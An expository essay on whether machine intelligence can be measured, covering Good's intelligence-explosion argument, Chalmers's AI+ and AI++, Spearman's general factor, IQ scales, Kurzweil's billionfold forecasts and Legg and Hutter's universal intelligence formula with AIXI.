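# Superhuman intelligence and the meaning and measurement of "intelligence"

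## What an intelligence explosion is, and what intelligence tests measure

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, far beyond the human level, in which each generation of machines designs a better one. The result would usually be called superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess engine does not qualify because it can do nothing except play chess, even though it beats everyone alive at that. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back at least to 1959, but for most of the time since then, academics left it to science fiction, popular books and internet forums.

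Disputes about an intelligence explosion tend to mix the question of whether the amount of intelligence would grow with the question of whether the word "intelligence" would change its meaning. Around 1900, the word "computer" meant a person who did calculations for a living, so anyone who says that the world has far more computers now than it had then is reporting both a growth in numbers and a change of meaning. This misleads nobody, because anyone can count the people and the machines separately. Intelligence is harder, because nobody can say that it has grown without some way of measuring how much of it there was.

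### Good's argument

The best-known account of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could build a better machine than any that people could build. That second machine would be an even better designer and could build a third. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He guessed that such a machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's language models. He also guessed,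 wrongly, that it would arrive before 2000.

The definition doesn't require a numerical score. One can compare the machine with people at each activity separately, just as one can tell that a decathlete has beaten a rival in all ten events without deciding how to combine the results. An overall comparison requires that decision only if the machine is better at some activities and worse at others. An earlier version of the argument doesn't require the machine to be better at everything. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) supposed only a machine "good enough" for people to set it to work designing a better one, and such a machine might be hopeless at law or music.

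The weak point in Good's argument is that it doesn't establish how much each machine improves on the last. In *The Singularity*, the first long treatment of the argument by a prominent academic philosopher, Chalmers (2010) calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also describes how it could fail. Suppose a 10 percent gain in one generation yields only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine would be more intelligent than its maker, as in Good's argument, but there would be no explosion, because intelligence would level off about 21 percent above the starting point.

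A speed explosion is a rapid rise in how fast computation runs, which need not make any mind more intelligent. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the new hardware. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the total never passes four years, however many doublings follow. Physical limits would stop this at some point. Chalmers treats speed explosions and intelligence explosions as logically independent, since either could happen without the other. He stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence, though not everyone accepts this.

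### Chalmers's three grades

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

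Good's reasoning supports only the last of these. For the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on the observation that programmers can nearly always improve a program. He notes that biological reproduction, the current standard method of producing human-level intelligence, is not obviously improvable in the same way. He sets cautious dates, allowing centuries for the first premise to come true and using "soon" to mean within decades. All of the premises hold only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

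He states openly that all of this assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems. Without that assumption, "AI+" and "AI++" make no sense. For the main argument, he supposes a measure that assigns an intelligence value to any system. The value depends only on behaviour, so nobody has to settle first whether a machine understands anything or is conscious. Later in the paper, he tries to rebuild the argument from narrower capacities, without the word "intelligence".

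Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers lecture on the subject, objected on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that intelligence is notoriously hard to define and harder to quantify. He argued that telling AI from AI+ or AI++ would require quantifying it. He is right about AI++, because the clause about the mouse compares two distances, but the objection seems too strong for AI+, which needs only a ranking.

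The human side of the comparison is also imprecise. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) examines how companies define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's term for roughly human-level machines. Google, for example, defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan point out that "humans" in such definitions could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody. Chalmers specifies the average person for AI and the most intelligent person for AI+. But naming a most intelligent person presupposes that people can be ranked in a single order, which is open to question.

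### The general factor

They do, roughly, and the evidence is more than a century old. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared boys at a preparatory school on their examination results, their musical talent and their pitch discrimination, which is the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. For each pair of subjects he calculated a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of results rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they have no such connection, and negative when people who do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, reported these values:

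| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Musical talent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation in the table is positive. Boys who were good at classics were also good at French, as one would expect, but they were also better at hearing small differences in pitch, which is surprising. Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination (0.40). The correlations also follow an order, with a value rising in only one place as you read down the columns.

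A single shared ability would produce this pattern. If two tests share only one factor, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with that factor. Fitting one factor to Spearman's table gives it a correlation of about 0.96 with classics and 0.65 with music. This predicts a correlation of 0.62 between the two subjects, close to the observed 0.63. Spearman concluded that dissimilar subjects correlate only because they all draw, to different degrees, on some common function "or group of Functions". Psychologists now call this the general factor, or *g*.

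Spearman's data were thin. His pitch figures came from the 22 boys who were taking music lessons, and he wrote that the law needed far more evidence. Later studies supplied it but found a smaller factor. After correcting for errors of measurement, Spearman had credited the common function with 74 percent of the differences between boys in mathematics and 99 percent in classics. According to *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci*, a genetic study of cognitive ability, hundreds of later studies have found that a single factor accounts for around 40 percent of the variation in people's scores on a diverse set of tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities, such as memory or spatial reasoning, and from the particular tests. The general factor depends little on which tests the psychologist picks. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*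 notes that when a large group takes two quite different sets of tests, the two general factors correlate highly and rank people in much the same order.

The same review calls it a mystery why scores correlate. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a paper on the psychology behind the factor, contrasts two interpretations of *g*. In the common one, *g* is a real attribute of people and a cause of their test performance. In the other, it is a consequence of the scores, much as a price index is calculated from prices and does not push them up. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed early on that the correlations do not require a single cause. If a mind consisted of 100 small independent processes and each test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25 processes, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5 even though the mind had no general ability.

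On either reading, *g* describes how differences in people's abilities correlate. Unlike weight, it is defined only by comparing a person with others. So the human evidence, though solid, leaves open whether abilities correlate in the same way among machines.

### How an IQ comes about

Most people encounter the general factor as an IQ, or intelligence quotient. The first IQs were calculated by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplying by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 125. This method doesn't work for adults, because nobody knows what it would mean for a forty-year-old to have the mind of a typical sixty-year-old. The publisher of a modern test gives it to a large sample of people, ranks their raw scores, and converts each rank into a number so that the numbers follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation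 (the usual measure of spread) of 15. Someone who does better than about 84 percent of the sample gets 115, and someone who does better than about 98 percent gets 130. About 1 person in 260 scores 140 or higher, and about 1 in 44 scores 70 or lower.

An IQ is therefore a norm-referenced score, which gives a person's place within a population rather than an amount of anything. The average stays at 100 because publishers reset it whenever they draw a new sample, even though raw scores rose through much of the twentieth century by the equivalent of about three points a decade. If everyone became much more able overnight, the average IQ on the next edition of the test would still be 100. A machine that outscored everyone in the sample would fall outside the range that the ranking covers.

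### Why 140 is not twice 70

The claims a number can support depend on the kind of scale it comes from. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how freely their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

Placings in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. The winner may have finished a metre or a whole lap ahead, and labelling the first three places 1, 5 and 90 instead of 1, 2 and 3 would lose no information. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale. Its steps are equal, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. Mass is measured on a ratio scale, which has both equal steps and a true zero. Four kilograms is twice as much as two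 kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds or ounces.

A person with an IQ of 140 can't be said to have twice the intelligence of a person with an IQ of 70, because the ratio of their scores depends on how the scale was set. Psychologists chose 100 for the average, much as Celsius chose the freezing point of water for a reference mark. If they had chosen 0 and kept everything else, the same two people would score 40 and minus 30. With an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, they would score about 767 and 300. Their rank order is the same on all three scales.

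Even the steps are doubtful. The gap between 100 and 115 equals the gap between 115 and 130 because the publisher fitted the scores to a bell curve, and that is no evidence that the ability underneath comes in equal steps too. Stevens's own verdict was that intelligence tests are ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and that psychologists can get by without defining zero intelligence. (They also average their scores, which on an ordinal scale is strictly improper. Stevens conceded that it often leads to fruitful results.)

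Claims about machine intelligence also require different kinds of scale. Calling a machine "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" requires only an ordinal scale. Chalmers's AI++ requires an interval scale that extends from mice through people to machines. "Ten percent more intelligent" requires a ratio scale, as does Chalmers's suggestion that superintelligence might be defined as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. No IQ test provides such a scale, and if the choice of scale is arbitrary, growth that looks explosive on one scale can look gradual on another.

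The bigger claims could still be true. People knew that fire is hotter than ice long before anyone built a thermometer, and temperature eventually got a true zero from physics, not from closer study of how hot things feel. Someone might find a true zero for intelligence in a similar way.

### Machines in December 2026, and four views of them

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Sixteen years later, the question is no longer remote. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major mathematical problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent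 in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). There are also signs of Good's loop. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely in large part because AI was helping with the research. But in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang had one of the strongest public models choose between pairs of safety research proposals, and it agreed with experts less often than random guessing would.

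People who look at such a record disagree about what, if anything, is increasing. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks that intelligence itself is increasing, that it will multiply enormously, and that people will share in the gain by merging with their machines. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have proposed a single scale for every possible agent, from the simplest to an ideal limit, based on how well the agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Others answer that there are many abilities and no single scale for them, so "more intelligent" has no general meaning once a system is good at some things and bad at others. Still others think a superhuman mind would be the same kind of mind as a human one, only faster and with more memory.

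## Kurzweil's view: intelligence multiplied a billionfold and merged with machines

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would leave people far behind. Kurzweil, who built an early machine for reading print aloud to blind people and now works on AI at Google, thinks people will be part of it. He calls this event the Singularity and expects it in 2045. His books and talks variously predict that intelligence will have grown a millionfold, a billionfold or trillions-fold by then or later. The figures differ mostly because they count different things.

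Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The blog post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes this definition alongside Legg and Hutter's, which doesn't mention resources. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter consider a clause about limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong". On Kurzweil's definition, a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis after two tests is more intelligent than one who needs twenty. Buying the second doctor a bigger laboratory might help the patients, but it wouldn't make the doctor more intelligent. This is awkward for Kurzweil, because his most famous number measures the amount of equipment rather than how well it is used.

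### The merger

Kurzweil treats the history of the universe as a history of information processing. In *The Singularity Is Near*, whose first chapter is online as the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), he divides that history into six epochs. The first four are those of atoms, DNA, brains and technology, each building on what came before. In the fifth, human thought merges with technology, and in the sixth, the resulting intelligence spreads through the universe.

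Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines because brains and computers are good at different things. A brain has around a hundred trillion connections working at once, which makes it excellent at recognising patterns, but the connections are slow and the skull has no room for more. Computers are fast, recall facts exactly and can copy what they learn to one another, whereas a person who has learned French can't copy that knowledge to someone else. In 2005 Kurzweil imagined billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, working from inside the brain's capillaries. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, he expects people in the 2030s to connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to simulated neurons in the cloud. He regards the smartphone as a clumsy first version because it extends people's memory but takes several seconds to answer.

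The biological part of such a mind would soon contribute very little. Suppose the machine part starts with the same capacity as the brain and doubles every year, the rate Kurzweil gave in 2005, while the brain's capacity stays the same. After ten years, the machine part would have about a thousand times the brain's capacity, and the brain would supply about 0.1 percent of the total.

Kurzweil insists that the result is still human intelligence, and writes that "future machines will be human", whether or not they are biological. One of his reasons is that they will derive from biological designs and belong to a civilisation that already consists of people and machines. This reason seems weak, because a pocket calculator belongs to the same civilisation and nobody calls it human. His other reason is that humans are the species that seeks to go beyond its limits, but a machine that had never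 merged with anybody could do that too.

The merger matters more for the question of whose intelligence grows. If the same computers stood in a warehouse, the world would contain just as much computation, but nobody's own mind would be larger. Whether the merger is desirable is a separate dispute. Kurzweil thinks it would fulfil humanism, but *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, The New Republic's review of his 2024 book, calls the idea the antithesis of humanism as we know it.

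### Where the billion comes from

In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed the argument from the book. The estimate for a single brain goes back to an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Together they give this calculation:

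1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, and each connection performs about 200 calculations per second. That makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 Kurzweil used 10¹⁶.
2. Ten billion people, a generous round number, have 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ calculations per second between them.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy hardware that performs 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all those brains.
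4. The world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing, which is 10⁹ lots of $1,000.
5. One year's new hardware will therefore perform 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second.
6. Dividing by the 10²⁶ of all human brains gives 10⁹, or a billion.

Once $1,000 buys computing capacity equivalent to all of humanity's, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much. Kurzweil's billionfold increase is in the computing capacity of the hardware manufactured in one year, not in the number of problems anyone can solve, a test score, or the power of any single mind.

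AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil also compares one year's production of computers with the whole population of brains, when he should count all the computers in use. This makes little difference, because if production doubles every year, all the computers ever made have at most twice the capacity of the latest year's output.

The third step is much more doubtful. In 2005 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020. In an October 2024 interview, included in *Ray Kurzweil*, an online collection of transcripts of his talks, he put the best new chip at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. That is 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, a twentieth of the forecast, four years after the forecast date. The shortfall comes from slower growth than he predicted. He expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, and the formula in his 2001 essay implies a doubling about every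 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2024 and 8 months in 2045. But his 2024 book gives the current doubling time as 16 months.

At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the 2070s. A trillion dollars spent in 2045 would buy about 275 times the capacity of all human brains, far less than a billion times.

Kurzweil now multiplies the gains in hardware by the gains in software. If better software halved the computation needed for a given task every year, that would make up most of the difference by 2045, and he thinks hardware and software together have lately improved AI far faster than that. Better software also fits his definition of intelligence, since it gets more out of the same resources, but he was not counting it in 2005.

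### A million, a billion, trillions

Other people's reports of the billion vary. IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011) applies it to the intelligence of the whole "human machine civilization", and Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him applying it to "our effective intelligence". Neither is the output of one year's factories. Kurzweil has also used several other multipliers:

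| Stated in | Multiplier | What grows | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A billion, in 2045 | Machine intelligence created in that year | All human intelligence in 2005 |
| 2005 | Trillions, undated | The intelligence of our future civilisation | Our civilisation's intelligence now |
| 2005 | Trillions of trillions, by 2100 | The machine part of our intelligence | Unaided human intelligence |
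| 2024 | Millions, by 2045 | The computing power of people's extended minds | The computing power of their brains |
| 2025 | A million, in 2045 | Our intelligence after the merger | Our unenhanced intelligence |

Kurzweil may have retreated in lowering his figure from a billion to a million, or he may assume that most computers will be used for something other than extending people's minds. If ten billion people shared the 10³⁵ calculations per second equally, each would get a billion brains' worth, a thousand times more than he now predicts.

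The smaller number is easier to believe. If hardware keeps improving at the sixteen-month pace, the computing power of a million brains will cost about $360,000 in 2045. Kurzweil mentions that some estimates of the brain's computing power are a hundred times lower than his, which would reduce the cost to about $3,600.

Computation can be measured on a ratio scale, so "a million times as much computation" makes sense, but "a million times as much intelligence" may not. Kurzweil moves from claims about computation to claims about intelligence without providing a scale for intelligence.

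*The Six Epochs* gives an example in which the multiplier for intelligence doesn't affect the result. Kurzweil asks what 1,000 scientists could achieve if each were 1,000 times more intelligent than today's scientists and worked 1,000 times faster. He answers that a year would be like a millennium for them. Later, when they are a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, he says they will make a century of progress in an hour. Both answers follow from the speed alone, since a thousand years is a thousand times one year and a million hours is about 114 years.

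### "Necessary but not sufficient"

The obvious objection is that computing power isn't intelligence, since fast computers can't do anything without software. Kurzweil partly agrees. In 2001 he called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, and in 2005 he wrote that brain size and computer capacity enable intelligence but that neither alone determines it.

Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. In 2005 he reported that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had modeled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He concluded that they would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts replies that he argues for fast progress in software without measuring it in years or comparing it with progress in hardware. His argument therefore doesn't show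 that the software will arrive when the hardware does. AI Impacts adds that machines can have some advantages over people, such as accuracy, without being better overall.

The reverse engineering did not go as Kurzweil expected. The notable neuroscience news in the October 2024 interview was a complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain. But the software arrived anyway, in the form of language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil praises neural networks because they let people solve problems "without understanding them". He was wrong about where the software would come from, and I. J. Good's guess about artificial neural circuitry was closer. Still, Kurzweil was right that cheap computation would make the software possible, which counts against the people who dismissed his hardware charts as irrelevant to AI.

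AI Impacts also asks why the Singularity should happen when the hardware produced in a year reaches a billion times the computing power of all human brains. On Kurzweil's 2005 figures, the world would be producing hardware equivalent to all human brains every year by the early 2030s. He says this expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough to count as the Singularity. AI Impacts sees no reason why it wouldn't be, and suggests that the billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened.

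The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis pressed him on nearly the same point in the October 2024 interview, asking why the Singularity would wait until 2045 if machines reach the human level in 2029. Kurzweil answered that having machines with human abilities is like having more humans, which is useful but isn't the Singularity. By 2045, he said, people will have merged with AI and become a million times more intelligent, and nobody can say what that will be like. This explains what he means by "Singularity", but not why the threshold should be a millionfold increase rather than a thousandfold or ten millionfold one.

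Asked whether self-improving AI would bring a sudden intelligence explosion, Kurzweil said no and placed himself in the "slow school". He believes, as Good did, that machines will redesign themselves, but he expects this to produce exponential growth over years.

### Looking past the event horizon

Kurzweil borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, where 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero, and from physics, where it means the infinitely dense centre of a black hole. He doesn't expect anything to become infinite. He cares about the comparison with the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that nobody outside can see past because no light escapes. He says people with ordinary brains similarly struggle to see what a far more intelligent civilisation would think and do.

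Taken strictly, this would rule out most of what he writes about the future. He replies that physicists have drawn many conclusions about black holes without having been inside one, and that human powers of abstraction are good enough to draw conclusions about life after the Singularity too. He ended his first book, written in the 1980s, at the horizon, and he says he felt able to look beyond it only after another twenty years of thinking.

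Kurzweil is right that people can reason about things they can't see. But physicists reason about black holes with general relativity, which they have tested in many other places, and nobody has a comparable theory of minds. Kurzweil instead has his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that each advance in technology makes the next one come faster. Even if it holds, people can use it only to predict roughly how much computation they will have, not what a mind with a million times more computation would understand or want.

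In the 2024 book, he ties the horizon more firmly to the observer. He says the shift is beyond us "with our current level of intelligence", but that people will improve quickly enough to adapt as it happens. Just as someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing its horizon, someone who merged with a machine gradually might not notice a boundary.

### More of it, or a different concept?

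Kurzweil constantly says that there will be vastly more intelligence, and he puts numbers on the increase. In a few places he comes close to saying that the concept of intelligence will also change, but each time he seems to mean something else.

He writes, for example, that the Singularity will transform the concepts that give meaning to people's lives, but his examples are business models and the cycle of life and death. He predicts a change in "the nature of our ability to understand", and then explains that we will become vastly smarter. In the strongest passage, from the 2024 book, he says that extra layers of neocortex will unlock "entirely new modes of thought". The word "intelligence" could cover these without changing its meaning, much as "music" covered jazz when it appeared. He does expect the meaning of "human" to change, and says it will move beyond its biological origins.

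If anything, Kurzweil wants "intelligence" to keep its meaning. He dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound unreal. He also recounts that Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said in October 2014 that a machine able to describe the content of an image was at least two decades away. Google showed one the next month, and Poggio then questioned whether the ability was true intelligence. Kurzweil sees this as raising the standard for intelligence, though others might see it as a change in the concept. He thinks everyone tends to do this, and that it makes progress look smaller than it is.

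For Kurzweil, a computer's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess showed what the doubling of computer power could do. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter note that tasks once thought to require intelligence turned out to be trivial for machines, and that even chess largely reduces to brute-force search. They conclude instead that "our concept of intelligence will continue to evolve" as technology advances.

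Kurzweil has good reason to resist changing the concept of intelligence, since his multipliers make sense only if the word means the same thing for people today and for merged minds. But if a merged mind thinks in ways that people today can't imagine, it is hard to see what would be "a million times" greater, apart from the hardware.

### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has not changed either of his predicted dates. He first predicted in 1999 that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. By his account, most of the several hundred experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 expected human-level AI to take a century. Forecasts have since moved closer to his, and some have been earlier. He reports that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date in May 2022 and later came as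 early as 2026.

Meanwhile, his standard for human-level AI has become stricter. In the October 2024 interview he agreed that it means matching any human at anything that person can do, which is far harder than passing for an average person in a chat, but he kept the date. In Barcelona in March 2025 he again gave 2029 for artificial general intelligence and 2045 for the millionfold expansion, and called the latter "a conservative estimate". A Hungarian news report from September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, says he still stands by his forecasts.

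In October 2026 the economist John Quiggin republished his sceptical review of the 2005 book under the title *The Singularity has been postponed*, remarking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. Kurzweil's forecasts, whatever else is wrong with them, don't fit the joke that fusion is always 20 years away, because his dates haven't moved. In 2005 he put human-level AI 24 years away and the Singularity 40 years away, and those dates are now three and 19 years away.

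## The view that one scale covers every possible mind

Kurzweil writes of multiplying intelligence but gives no scale for measuring it. Legg and Hutter set out to build one. After reviewing some 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they proposed their own in *Universal Intelligence*: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each phrase mathematically, producing a formula that gives every possible agent, whether a fly, a person or a machine not yet built, a number between 0 and 1.

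If the formula works, its score depends only on what the agent itself does. Unlike an IQ, the score isn't norm-referenced, so it stays the same no matter how many other agents there are. The definition doesn't refer to human beings. Such a scale could in principle support Chalmers's comparison all the way from mice through people to superintelligence.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and since the environment determines what earns reward, nearly any task fits. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if it is right. With fair coins, a guess of one head is right half the time, while a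 guess of zero or two is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will work this out after some rounds and change its guess. Nobody has to explain the rules to the agent, so the setup can also be used for animals, such as dogs, that couldn't understand an explanation.

The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where the symbols have these meanings:

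- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. How the rule works inside makes no difference.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
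- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. One extra bit of program halves it, and ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth.
- Σ (sigma) stands for adding up the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the universal intelligence score.

The weights given to different problems matter a great deal. According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, no method beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. When critics cite the theorem, Legg and Hutter reply that their formula doesn't count problems equally. Some have to count for more, and they favour the simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest of several hypotheses that fit the data. IQ tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with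 58, but IQ tests give no credit for that answer.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection seems reasonable. Preferring simple explanations has worked well in this universe, but it is less obvious that this preference should define intelligence in every possible universe.

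The formula gives sensible results for simple agents. Legg and Hutter start with an agent that only keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation. It should score higher than an agent that acts at random. It should also score higher than Deep Blue, the chess computer, because Deep Blue fails at everything except chess, and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. An agent that also remembers its previous action does better still. Looking ahead helps too, as in an environment modelled on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a little each turn and climbing earns nothing until the ride down on the next turn. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting, but an agent that maximizes only its next reward will never climb.

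### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. Hutter had defined it some years earlier, and he and Legg derived the score from it. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation it updates the weights by the ordinary rules of probability, so hypotheses that made wrong predictions drop out. It then considers every possible future exchange with the environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

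Even AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Every "yes" earns the note until the 13th, when a "yes" gets the player shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and live, while AIXI would presumably say "yes" and die. AIXI ranks highest because no other agent does better on average, given the weights.

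Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K. To be sure you had found the shortest program for something, you would have to run all the shorter ones and check their output. Some of those never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which. Even if K were available, working through all possible futures would be infeasible. Legg and Hutter suggest that a practical test could instead use Levin complexity, which also counts a program's running time. An early sequence-completion test called the C-test had shown that Levin complexity can be calculated.

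Programs can approach AIXI from below, improving as they get more computing power. According to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal step up in intelligence. They also point out that AIXI can't consider a world that contains AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't.

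Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that scoring very low on this scale is as hard as scoring very high. The lowest score goes to AIXI's "twin sister", which does all the same calculations and then picks the worst action. An agent that acts at random scores somewhere in between, and by convention the rewards can be set up so that it gets one half or zero. So although the score isn't norm-referenced, it is not clearly a ratio scale for intelligence. Twice the score means twice the expected reward, but whether it means twice the intelligence depends on which level of performance is set to zero.

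### A case with three environments

Suppose that there were only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits, and that two agents earned these rewards in them:

| Environment | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Third | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.45 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.55, and B's is 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5375. A therefore ranks as slightly more intelligent, although B does far better in two of the three environments.

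On a different reference machine, the third environment has the one-bit program and the first has the three-bit program, so the weights reverse. A's score falls to 0.2875 and B's rises to 0.725, which makes B more intelligent by a wide margin even though neither agent behaves differently.

This can happen because a reference machine is in effect a programming language, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of Lisp, a language built around lists. A reference machine like Lisp would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly with lists, and one like the logic language Prolog would give more weight to those with logical rules.

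Mathematicians who work with Kolmogorov complexity mostly don't worry about the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can run any other's programs through an interpreter of fixed length, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says the standard practice is to treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all universal machines. This is reasonable when the task is to predict a long sequence, since the wrong machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. But the universal intelligence score puts those bits in an exponent. In the toy case, a change of two bits multiplied the third environment's weight by four. An interpreter 100 bits long could allow a weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

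### How bad it gets

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike showed how large the effect can be when the choice of machine is unrestricted.

One of their constructions uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", meaning zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to "heaven", meaning full reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. As a result, AIXI scores no more than 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, however stupid it is afterwards.

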